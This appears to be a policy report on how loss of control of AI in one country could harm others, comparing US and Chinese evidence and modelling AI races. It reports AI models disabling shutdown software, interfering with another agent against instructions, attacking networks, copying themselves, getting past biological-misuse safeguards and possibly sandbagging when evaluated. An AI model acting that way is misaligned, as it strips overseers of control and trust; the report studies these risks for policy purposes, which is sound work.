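Open-weight models have spread widely. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights and sell access to them at low prices. He reports that agents based on models from one of them, DeepSeek, are 12 times more likely than American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. Remler worries mainly about how the Chinese state could use this, but he notes that foreign users acquire the vulnerabilities "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". American models pose the same problem. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company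 in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the law is unsettled on whether Meta bears any responsibility.

In late 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the frontier. If the gap stays that small, a dangerous ability that first appears in a well-guarded American model could appear in a freely available one less than a year later.

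The ARTEX case shows that recalling a tool after its release achieves little. Its author withdrew it on 8 October after the reports of attacks, but copies and modified versions kept circulating, according to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that a month later the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 computers with an ARTEX control panel open to the public internet. This is a case of misuse, and ARTEX connects to models rather than being one, but published model weights would be just as hard to withdraw.

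Users can keep harm from spreading to them by testing a model before they rely on it, and by keeping a second supplier or a manual way of working. China's luck in 2024 suggests that rivals who avoid each other's software are partly protected from each other's mistakes. This protection is far from complete, since Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during an emergency. Countries that buy from both sides are less protected.

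The models are already used abroad, so sceptics have a weak case for doubting that a flaw could affect other countries. They have a stronger case for doubting that the harm would be severe, because no known flaw in a widely used model has caused serious failures in several countries at once. Users who have altered their copies in different ways also might not all be affected by the same flaw.

### Failures that spread through trade and markets

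A failure that stays inside one country can also hurt others. If an AI system disables a large port, an electricity grid or a payment network, foreign customers can lose goods, power or money even if the AI never interferes with their systems. This happens only if they depend on what was disabled and the outage lasts longer than their reserves.

A failure in one country can harm people in another who rely on the system that failed. On 14 August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms at a power company in Ohio, so its operators did not realise that lines were failing. The blackout that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. NotPetya also harmed Maersk customers whose own computers were fine, because they could not get their containers.

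Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain why AI could make such accidents more common. In complex systems, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, with little slack between them, operators have no time to work out what is happening. AI agents add unpredictable behaviour to these systems and act faster than people can follow.

Finance is a likely route for harm to spread from one country to others. AISI examined over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Many earlier tools only let the AI read and analyse data, but by mid-2025 new ones increasingly let it carry out transactions such as trades and transfers. The listings do not show how much money agents control. A large loss would require many agents to make the same mistake at once, for example by selling the same assets because they all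 run on the same model.

The danger to other countries depends partly on how governments react. Tran counts financial crises and attacks on infrastructure among the risks that need a fast, coordinated response, but notes that governments are tempted to act alone in ways that may conflict. A country might block payments or exports to protect itself and so pass the damage on to others.

The damage can be stopped at many points. Exchanges can suspend trading, central banks can lend, grid operators can disconnect from a failing neighbour, and importers can keep stockpiles. Most of these defences already exist and work regardless of what caused the failure.

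Nobody has yet traced an international crisis to an AI system outside its operator's control. But other kinds of accident have crossed borders so often that a sceptic would have to explain why AI accidents should be different. A better sceptical argument is that countries usually recover. The exceptions are Jackson's gloomiest scenarios, in which incidents are so frequent that countries are repeatedly harmed by failures that others caused. These scenarios are hypothetical, and Jackson gives no probabilities for them. Countries that use little AI would fare especially badly in them, because they would suffer the harm but get few of the benefits.

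### Help with biological and other weapons

A model that has escaped its developer's safeguards could contribute to a biological attack by helping people who want to make a weapon, or by trying to make one itself and finding people or automated laboratories to do the physical work. Either route would still require turning information into a working pathogen, producing enough of it and releasing it. The attack would threaten distant countries mainly if the disease spread from person to person. Chemical weapons can also kill many people, but they do not multiply as pathogens do.

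The evidence concerns models helping people, and none of it involves a system outside human control. AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus than those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model also succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks. Writing a feasible plan is still a long way from making a weapon.

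Developers' safeguards have improved. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a method that reliably defeated one model's protections against biological misuse, but over seven hours for a model released six months later. They still found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested. Such safeguards are much less effective on a stolen or open-weight copy.

The physical steps of a biological attack offer the best chances to intervene. Suppliers can screen orders for genetic material, laboratories can control access, and health services can detect an outbreak early. Screening in one country is of limited use if an attacker can order from another, but vaccines and disease surveillance help wherever the weapon came from.

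The harm from a contagious pathogen would not stay in one country, as COVID-19 showed. A sceptic therefore has to argue that a biological weapon of this kind would never exist. The difficulty of laboratory work is a serious reason to think so, but the AISI studies suggest that models are making some of it easier.

### A system that could disempower people everywhere

In the most extreme case, an AI system becomes too capable for any government to stop, whichever country it started in. It would have to pursue aims that conflict with human control, gain enough money, computers and influence to act on them, and overcome the resistance of every state, including any with powerful AI of their own. The intrusions and copying described above might be early steps.

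There is no direct evidence that any current system could do this. AISI's 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report calls the possibility uncertain but says that many experts take it seriously. One worry is that a model might hide its abilities during tests, and its developers would not know how dangerous it was. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no model that had reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose, but it acknowledged that its method could have missed some cases.

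Much of the disagreement is about how to combine the steps. They are probably not independent, because a system that is good enough at planning and research to get past one obstacle is more likely to get past the next. AISI saw a little of this in the Zero Energy test, where the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to get through defences that were new to them. A sceptic can point out that many things would have to go wrong, and that five independent steps with a 50% chance each would all happen only about 3% of the time. The chance would be higher if getting past one step made the next more likely, although nobody knows the true chance of any of the steps.

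People could stop this chain of events most easily at the start, by not building such a system or by keeping it confined. How much they could do later would depend on how large the system's advantage was. As with any Strict loss of control, being far from the country where it began would not protect anyone.

### How the routes compare

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

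| Route | Speed | Reach | Reversibility | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into foreign networks | Minutes to days | Any network the agent can reach and enter | Good where backups exist; poor for stolen secrets or physical damage | Strong for break-ins; weak for serious harm |
| Copies on computers abroad | Under an hour per copy in the laboratory | Computers with suitable processors | Poor after copies scatter | Laboratory tests only |
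| Flawed models already in use | Minutes through a cloud service; much slower with open weights | Everyone who relies on the model | Good for cloud services; poor for open weights | Strong for the spread of models; weak for serious harm |
| Trade and markets | Seconds in markets; days or weeks for goods | Trading partners and connected markets | Usually good, at a cost | Strong from other accidents; none yet from uncontrolled AI |
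| Biological and other weapons | Probably months to prepare; days to weeks to spread | Worldwide if contagious | Very poor | Moderate for help to people; none for a system acting alone |
| Disempowerment everywhere | Unknown | Worldwide | Probably none | Indirect and disputed |

Most failures will probably stay local. Companies deal with faulty software every day without anyone abroad noticing. But a single large failure can do more harm than thousands of small ones combined. Very few malicious programs have spread as NotPetya did, and it alone cost more than $10 billion.

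One route can also lead to another. An agent that breaks into a foreign network could leave a copy of itself there, and damage to a port's computers would spread further through trade. Some precautions therefore block more than one route. Cutting off an agent's internet access prevents it from entering foreign networks and from copying itself abroad, but doesn't protect foreign companies that have already downloaded a flawed model.

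## Which states are thought most likely to lose control, and on what evidence?

In Washington, China is usually thought the most likely to lose control of advanced AI. American analysts have written a lot about China's haste and weak safeguards, but most of their evidence concerns dangers other than loss of control, such as censorship, spying and help for criminals. The best-documented failures of control happened at American companies. None of this shows which country is more likely to have a serious failure, and no reliable estimate of the probability exists for either.

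The risk depends on how capable a country's AI systems are, how much they do unsupervised, and how carefully people handle them. Even a careful laboratory has many chances to make a mistake if it runs thousands of highly capable agents, while a careless one with weak models may do little harm. Critics of China mostly argue that its developers are careless. Those who consider the United States a risk point to the capability of its systems and to what has already gone wrong.

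### The American case against China

Drexel and Kelley argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that Beijing's hurry to make progress had invited disaster before. Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* gives their reasons. About four in five Chinese people were more optimistic than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. Kelley objected to the loose safety culture she saw behind this optimism, the willingness to do things Americans would not, and the habit of hiding disasters so that the public never learned from them. She did not think optimism was dangerous in itself.

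Drexel's examples were He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the genes of human embryos, and the handling of COVID-19. Kelley added that people who raised the alarm about COVID-19, the SARS outbreak of 2002 and HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s had been harassed or detained.

These examples come from medicine and public health, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. One of the accidents Kelley feared AI might repeat, the "flash crash" of 2010, happened in American financial markets. The point about whistleblowers is more likely to apply to AI. An engineer who notices that an AI agent has escaped has to tell someone with the power to act, and if speaking up is dangerous, the government will find out late. But the interview gives no example of this at a Chinese AI company.

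Kelley also doubted that China would become more cautious soon, because its media did not discuss the lessons of past failures. Drexel knew of Chinese writers on AI safety but could not tell whether they had any influence. This part of the argument is much weaker now that Chinese officials have written about loss of control in some detail, although official concern does not prove that companies have changed their behaviour.

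Drexel discussed loss of control directly in the later *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and compared it to the NotPetya attack. He considered three influences on catastrophic risk: diplomatic agreements, industry forums and each country's safety culture. He judged that China's "deficient safety culture" was probably the greatest source of danger, despite its government's regulations. This judgment covers loss of control along with other catastrophes. But outsiders can hardly measure a safety culture, and NotPetya is a poor example of a careless one because its creators released it on purpose.

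### What the "Red Lines" report found

Remler's June 2026 report for CNAS has much more evidence about Chinese AI itself. He set out to study risks that come from Communist Party rule. He largely left "uncontrolled autonomous behavior" to other researchers because it may not be unique to Chinese systems, and discussed it only where weak safeguards could make it worse. The table sorts some of his findings by type of danger.

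| Finding in Remler's report | Main danger | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's score for repeating party positions in Chinese rose from 9.3% to 25.7% after an update | Censorship | None |
| Services hosted in China route foreign users' data through Chinese infrastructure | Espionage | None |
| DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times likelier than American ones to follow malicious instructions | Misuse | Some: the user loses control, but an attacker gains it |
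| Tencent's Hunyuan models went from refusing 98% of harmful biological questions to refusing 6% | Misuse | Indirect: a sign of careless development |
| DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% likelier to write severely insecure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive topics | Insecure software | Some, if nobody intended it |
| MiniMax estimated that its M2.7 model handled 30% to 50% of its own development work | Industrial competition | Possible, if people stop checking the work |

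The biological results are the best evidence of carelessness. ByteDance's refusal rate fell from 96% to 7% and MiniMax's from 34% to below 1%, as the companies moved to models that reason before they answer. Refusals recovered only after public tests exposed the fall. Remler infers that Chinese developers add safety measures to match published scores instead of building them in. If he is right, they may also neglect problems that no public test measures. But a refusal test measures only whether a model will help a dangerous person, and a model that answers every question might still stop when its operator tells it to.

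The insecure code is more relevant to loss of control. Remler suggests that some of the political behaviour of Chinese models may have emerged from their training data without anyone designing it. If the insecure code arose in the same way, it would be a small case of misalignment, since neither the user nor the developer wanted it, but it would still be far from a system that nobody could stop.

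### What the US government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American government's public tests of Chinese models. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which produced the 12-fold figure in the table, covered performance, cost, security and censorship. CAISI also examined the abilities and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot.

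The most detailed evaluation is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. CAISI measured the model's general ability, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and willingness to answer dangerous questions. It did not test whether the model would exceed its instructions or resist being switched off.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. However, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it, so DeepSeek's poor result in 2025 does not hold for Chinese models in general.

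Remler complained in June that AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. A month later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, attempted cyberattacks when the testers asked it to, and its safeguards did not stop it. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts.

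All of this evidence concerns misuse or capability, and the capability results arguably count against the view that China is currently the more likely source of a disaster. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. A less capable system will usually do less damage if its operator loses control of it, but a lag of six or eight months doesn't provide much protection.

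Congress has come a little closer to the subject. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations might miss, possibly including a hidden tendency to escape control. However, the chairmen's foreword compares Chinese AI to Huawei equipment, which became embedded in American networks before Washington understood the danger. This is mainly a fear of depending on a rival's technology, and it would remain even if every Chinese model obeyed its operator perfectly.

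### A Chinese test for resisting shutdown

The most direct evidence about a Chinese model comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, when the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade it to interfere.

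OpenAI's o3 behaved similarly in Palisade Research's experiments. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies' models by safety, but they show that the fault occurs in models from more than one country.

Fangcun warned that the DeepSeek model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, and might act differently in ordinary use. It also found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access, which makes the result more credible. But the researchers could test only the public service, not the models that DeepSeek runs internally, and most of the American incidents involved internal testing.

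Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the evaluation did not reveal problems specific to DeepSeek, according to *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* in Global Times. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an obvious reason to prefer this reading. But Remler, a sharp American critic of Chinese AI, also acknowledges that uncontrolled behaviour may not be unique to Chinese systems.

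### The case against the United States

American companies are still ahead, so they will probably be the first to build a system capable enough to cause a disaster. They also have more computing power. Remler cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would have more than ten times as much as China if no advanced chips were exported there. A company with more processors can run more agents at once, and each agent is another opportunity for something to go wrong.

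The American lead in AI capability may be fragile. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. China could become the more likely source of a disaster if its developers caught up in capability but not in safety.

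In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This costs a fraction of what it would take to create those abilities from scratch. A company that catches up this way might have less experience of how such models fail, which is a plausible reason for concern, although the agencies' accusation is about theft.

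The incidents of 2026 are the strongest evidence for thinking the United States likely to lose control of advanced AI. Remler thinks Western researchers have focused so much on American models that they have exaggerated the danger from American technology and given Chinese developers "a free pass". He is right that American companies have had far more scrutiny, but their failures are still real.

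To compare the two countries fairly, outsiders would need to know how many agents each country's developers run, for how long and with what access to the internet. One break-in among billions of test runs might indicate better control than no break-ins among a few thousand. Neither side publishes enough for outsiders to make this comparison.

### How people in China describe the danger

Chinese officials also treat loss of control as a concern for China. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, includes preventing it among its principles. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that a later version warns that models may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive evaluators and conceal their abilities. The later version also says that agents able to use networks,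 run programs and handle files can take real actions outside their intended limits if monitoring or isolation is weak. What happened at OpenAI fits this description.

Remler, by contrast, argues that China's rules exist mainly to keep AI under party control, noting that version 2.0 of the Chinese framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks. Kelley asked in 2023 whether China's support for international standards was "all for show". They have a point about censorship, but a warning that models may deceive their evaluators does little to help a censor. A government that tolerates no independent centre of power has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody controls, so the simplest explanation is that Chinese officials worry about both social order and losing control of AI.

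Chinese research institutions founded the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions that can help organise research and represent China abroad, but it has no power to make a company stop a test. WIRED reported in June 2026 that people in China and the United States shared a fear of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI.

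Since the American incidents, Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, has told Global Times that a model may discover a strategy that works well in training but crosses limits people have set in the real world. He therefore wants outside monitoring while a system runs, in addition to alignment during training. He also said that AI might help develop its successors, in which case people would need to supervise the development process as well as the finished model. MiniMax's claim about M2.7 suggests that some Chinese companies are already moving towards using AI in this way.

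Other Chinese commentators reject American warnings outright. In September 2026 an editor's note in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), above a Chinese translation of Remler's report, called the report the product of confrontational thinking. The editors think Americans use the supposed threats to lobby for the suppression of China. Their complaint is understandable, since Remler does want tighter export controls and other measures to weaken China's AI industry. But objecting to his purpose doesn't show that his test results are wrong.

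### What outsiders can compare

Outsiders can see published documents, laws and some test results. These favour the United States on openness, but reveal less about safety.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish detailed frameworks | DeepSeek describes its testing and risk management in general terms |
| Published tests | Safety reports for some major releases | Results for 31 of 857 releases by nine companies |
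| Incident reporting | Several companies disclosed cases, mostly after the Hugging Face attack | Few public cases; Alibaba researchers described the ROME agent |
| Legal duties | California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents | Security assessment and registration before public release; no duties tied to a model's capability |
| Emergency plans | The 2025 AI Action Plan called for more federal capacity to respond to AI incidents | The national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents |

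The figures on published Chinese tests come from SemiAnalysis, an American research firm that reviewed releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, in The Indian Express, reports that only nine of the 857 releases had a safety result available by launch day. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. According to Arab 48, the firm counted different sizes and versions of a model separately and did not apply the main model's results to the others. The low percentage therefore partly reflects how many versions Chinese companies release. Companies may also have run tests they never published.

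In the same review, and more worryingly, SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests for all three main dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Chinese researchers do run such tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has published tests of whether agents will copy themselves. But a customer or foreign government that wants to know whether a particular Chinese model has passed such a test will usually find no published results.

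Published safety policies did not prevent the American failures, though. OpenAI had a detailed safety framework in place when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A published policy cannot stop an agent, but it lets outsiders check whether a company has kept its promises, and it can make the company more careful if breaking them has serious consequences.

Some of the legal differences favour China. Remler notes that Chinese rules give the authorities access to training data and to the models' internal numbers, and require developers to pass a broad security assessment before releasing a product to the public. Beijing may therefore be able to learn more about a Chinese company's model than Washington can about an American one. But much of that assessment concerns political content, and a check before public release would not catch an agent that escapes during training. An entry in a national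 emergency plan also doesn't prove that anyone has practised shutting down a runaway system. Remler found that the US government had also been slow to carry out its Action Plan.

### Smaller states and armed groups

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) question the assumption, made in most of this debate, that only a great power could lose control of a dangerous AI. They study civil wars, proxy wars, wars involving smaller states, and fighting by armed groups. One of their hypotheses is that such conflicts increase the expected harm from loss of control.

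They suggest three ways this could happen. An army short of time might deploy a system before anyone has checked it properly. A government that has lost officials and officers to a long war might let AI take over their work, giving it secret information and the power to issue orders. If something did go wrong in a war zone, outsiders might not see it, and there might be no authority with both the legal right and the physical access to switch the system off.

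There is some evidence that wars push armies towards automation. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that let one operator choose a target while a group of drones coordinated the strike among themselves, but the drones did what their operators wanted. Conflicts are also becoming more common. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues call this hypothesis the most speculative of the three they examine, and do not try to quantify it.

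They also give reasons why the effect might be small or even reversed. Commanders may prefer predictable systems because errors in battle have such serious consequences. AI could strengthen a weak administration by improving its records and coordination, and satellite images could make events in a war zone easier to see.

The argument depends on smaller states and armed groups having access to very capable AI, which open-weight models are making easier to get. Kimi K3, which could sometimes take over a weakly defended simulated network, was due for open-weight release within days of its launch. A government could download such a model without any engineers who understand how it might fail. For now, the most dangerous systems remain inside a few large companies, so smaller states are less likely than the United States or China to lose control of one, though they may be less able to recover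 if they do.

A country can also have an incident with AI it did not build, as Britain did when American models took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests. An operator that buys or borrows a model from a careful developer may still use it carelessly.

### Does a careless rival justify staying ahead?

Many American analysts argue that because China is careless, the United States must stay ahead and restrict China's access to advanced chips. In 2023 Drexel supported chip restrictions to limit China's access to the most dangerous capabilities, although he added that "nothing's foolproof". He also wanted to find ways to monitor dangerous work in Chinese laboratories.

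By 2025 he had turned this into a broader strategy. In *Promethean Rivalry* he argues that China is so uncooperative that, if it and the United States were nearly equal, both would abandon their standards to beat each other. He thinks a large American lead would avoid this, and he sees no better feasible alternative. Yet of the four areas of rivalry he examines, he rates the prospects for cooperation highest on catastrophic risk, though only "medium-low".

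Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a more cautious version of the argument. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies some time to build powerful AI more carefully. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

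In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. States would race because they believe the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If they are right, the loser has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. Racing also leaves both sides less time to learn how to control what they are building. Even the winning government might lose control of its AI, or concentrate so much power that it endangered its own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would be better off holding back, provided each could trust the other to do the same.

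That condition is the weakest part of their reply. If Drexel is right that China will not cooperate, restraint by the United States alone could leave the less careful country ahead, but if he is wrong, his strategy could create the race he fears. Evidence of a poor safety culture does not settle whether China would cooperate, because even a careless government may sign an agreement if it believes its own people could be killed by the other side's AI.

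Amodei's version avoids some of these objections, but only if companies use the extra time for safety. OpenAI's quick return to hacking tests in July 2026, after agents had taken over its internal software store, is a reason to doubt that they will. An American lead over China also does not give any one company a lead over its American competitors. Kimi K3's fall from third place to ninth in about two months shows how quickly those companies were releasing new models. They would need an agreement among themselves, or a law, before any of them could safely slow down.

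A government could restrict a rival's access to chips without racing to develop AI faster at home. The restrictions have had some effect. Remler reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek have acknowledged damage from chip shortages, and that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said early in 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. A Chinese developer with fewer processors will probably take longer to build a system that could cause a catastrophe, and can run fewer copies of it.

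But the restrictions also encourage Chinese developers to make models that need less computing power, which can spread to more computers. A larger American lead also doesn't make China's existing models safer, because having a better American model will not prevent a sufficiently capable Chinese one from doing serious harm abroad. Remler himself argues that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones.

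## Does making its own AI safe protect a state?

A state that makes its own AI safe protects itself from its own mistakes but not from a rival's. The remaining danger depends on how likely the rival is to lose control of its AI and how likely the damage is to cross the border.

Suppose state A loses control of its AI with probability *a* over some period, and its rival does so with probability *b*. If the rival loses control, the failure severely harms A with probability *s*. A avoids harm only if its own systems stay under control and nothing severe reaches it from the rival. If the two events are independent, A's total risk is:

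1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *sb*)

Nobody knows the real values, so the ones in this table are purely illustrative.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *s* | A's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 19% |
| A makes its own AI much safer | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 10.9% |
| A also shields itself from failures abroad | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.1 | about 3% |
| A makes its AI safer, but the rival rushes | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 15.9% |

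A tenfold improvement at home cuts A's risk by less than half. Even perfect safety at home would leave a risk of 10%, which is *s* times *b*. Once *a* is down to 0.01, reducing it to zero lowers A's risk by less than one percentage point, whereas cutting *s* from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it by about two.

In the last row, the rival's haste cancels more than half of A's gain. If *b* rose to about 0.36, A would be back at 19% despite its work.

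A country with no frontier AI has an *a* close to zero from the start, but it may face several sources of danger. If there are two frontier powers abroad, each with *b* at 0.20 and *s* at 0.5, the country's risk is 19%, the same as A's before A took any precautions.

### When the two failures are connected

The formula assumes that A's failure and the rival's are independent, which is probably wrong. If developers in both countries train their models by the same method, and that method has a hidden flaw, both could lose control for the same reason at about the same time.

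A is less likely to suffer any disaster at all if its own AI and foreign AI tend to fail together. If A's own 10% risk and the 10% risk from abroad always struck together, the total would be 10%, instead of 19% if they were independent. But A would then face both disasters at once, with its own AI out of action or under suspicion when it needed help. The formula leaves out this added harm because it counts a double disaster as one.

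If the rival steals a powerful model from A, *b* rises even though A has not lost control of its own AI. The value of *s* may rise too, since the stolen model may be more capable than anything the rival had built. Publishing the model's weights has the same effect.

### Is AI safety a weakest-link or a best-shot problem?

Economists call something a public good if everyone can benefit from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains why companies and states may spend too little on AI safety. Whoever takes a precaution pays the whole cost, but everyone benefits, including those who did nothing.

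How serious this is depends on the way individual efforts combine. Usually they add up, as cuts in carbon emissions do. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest effort sets the level for everyone. If each resident of a low-lying island looks after one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts, as when many laboratories look for a cure and one of them finds it.

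A review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives polio eradication as an example of a weakest-link problem, since it requires every country to take part. Climate policy is different because small countries such as Monaco emit too little to matter.

Hirshleifer concluded that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and neglect best-shot goods more. People have reason to maintain their own stretch of a wall because nobody else can make up for a gap in it, but a laboratory looking for a cure can hope that another will find it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with volunteers and found the predicted pattern.

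AI safety has elements of both. Preventing an extreme loss of control is close to a weakest-link problem. If the disaster would reach A wherever it began, *s* is 1. With *a* at 0.01 and *b* at 0.30, A's risk is then 30.7%, and making its own AI perfectly safe would lower this only to 30%. Learning how to control AI is closer to a best-shot problem, because one laboratory could discover a method that everyone else then copies. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research can also make AI more capable. A state may therefore keep a discovery to itself.

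In less extreme failures, state A's own safety efforts give it some protection even if its rival is careless. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, studied milder versions of both types, in which the smallest or largest effort matters most but the others still count. Their examples include building dikes and controlling computer viruses. Most cross-border AI risks seem to belong in this group.

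Hirshleifer's finding might suggest that states will take enough care without much prompting, since each knows that its own lapse could ruin everyone. Jackson, by contrast, describes how scholars worried after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that an American company might not pay for protection if it expected its neighbours to leave themselves exposed and pass the damage on.

According to the formula, such fatalism about a careless rival makes sense only if disaster from abroad is close to certain. Each percentage point that A cuts from *a* lowers its total risk by 1 − *sb* points, so A keeps 90% of the benefit of its own precautions if *sb* is 0.1, and 10% if *sb* is 0.9.

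A more serious problem is that a developer that skimps on safety might win a race, while an islander who builds a low wall saves only some labour.

### What happens when caution can lose a race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

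Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level *p*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *p* × *e* to it. But lowering safety also adds danger in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance when *pe*/μ = 1/*n*, so the teams settle at *p* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that comes to 1 or more.

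Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. The table applies their formulas to a race with μ set at 2, so the teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
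| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Information about the teams' capabilities also increases the danger, because it gives a team that knows it is weak a reason to take risks, as it does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind.

In this model, a state's precautions don't protect it if it loses the race. A state could choose full safety, lose because of that choice, and then depend entirely on the winner's safety level. But this result depends on the strong assumptions that the race has a single finish, the first AI determines the outcome for every state, and nobody can defend against it.

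The result about information also depends heavily on the assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, open information was safer than private information, except when a small lead brought a much larger chance of victory. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the extreme case of that exception, in which the highest score always wins.

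### Can better safety knowledge make a race more dangerous?

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that masters the technology completely can use it without danger, so each state has a reason to wait, but its rival may deploy in the meantime.

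Better safety knowledge can make this race more dangerous. In one example, with enmity at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. An improvement that cut the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall chance of a disaster would go up.

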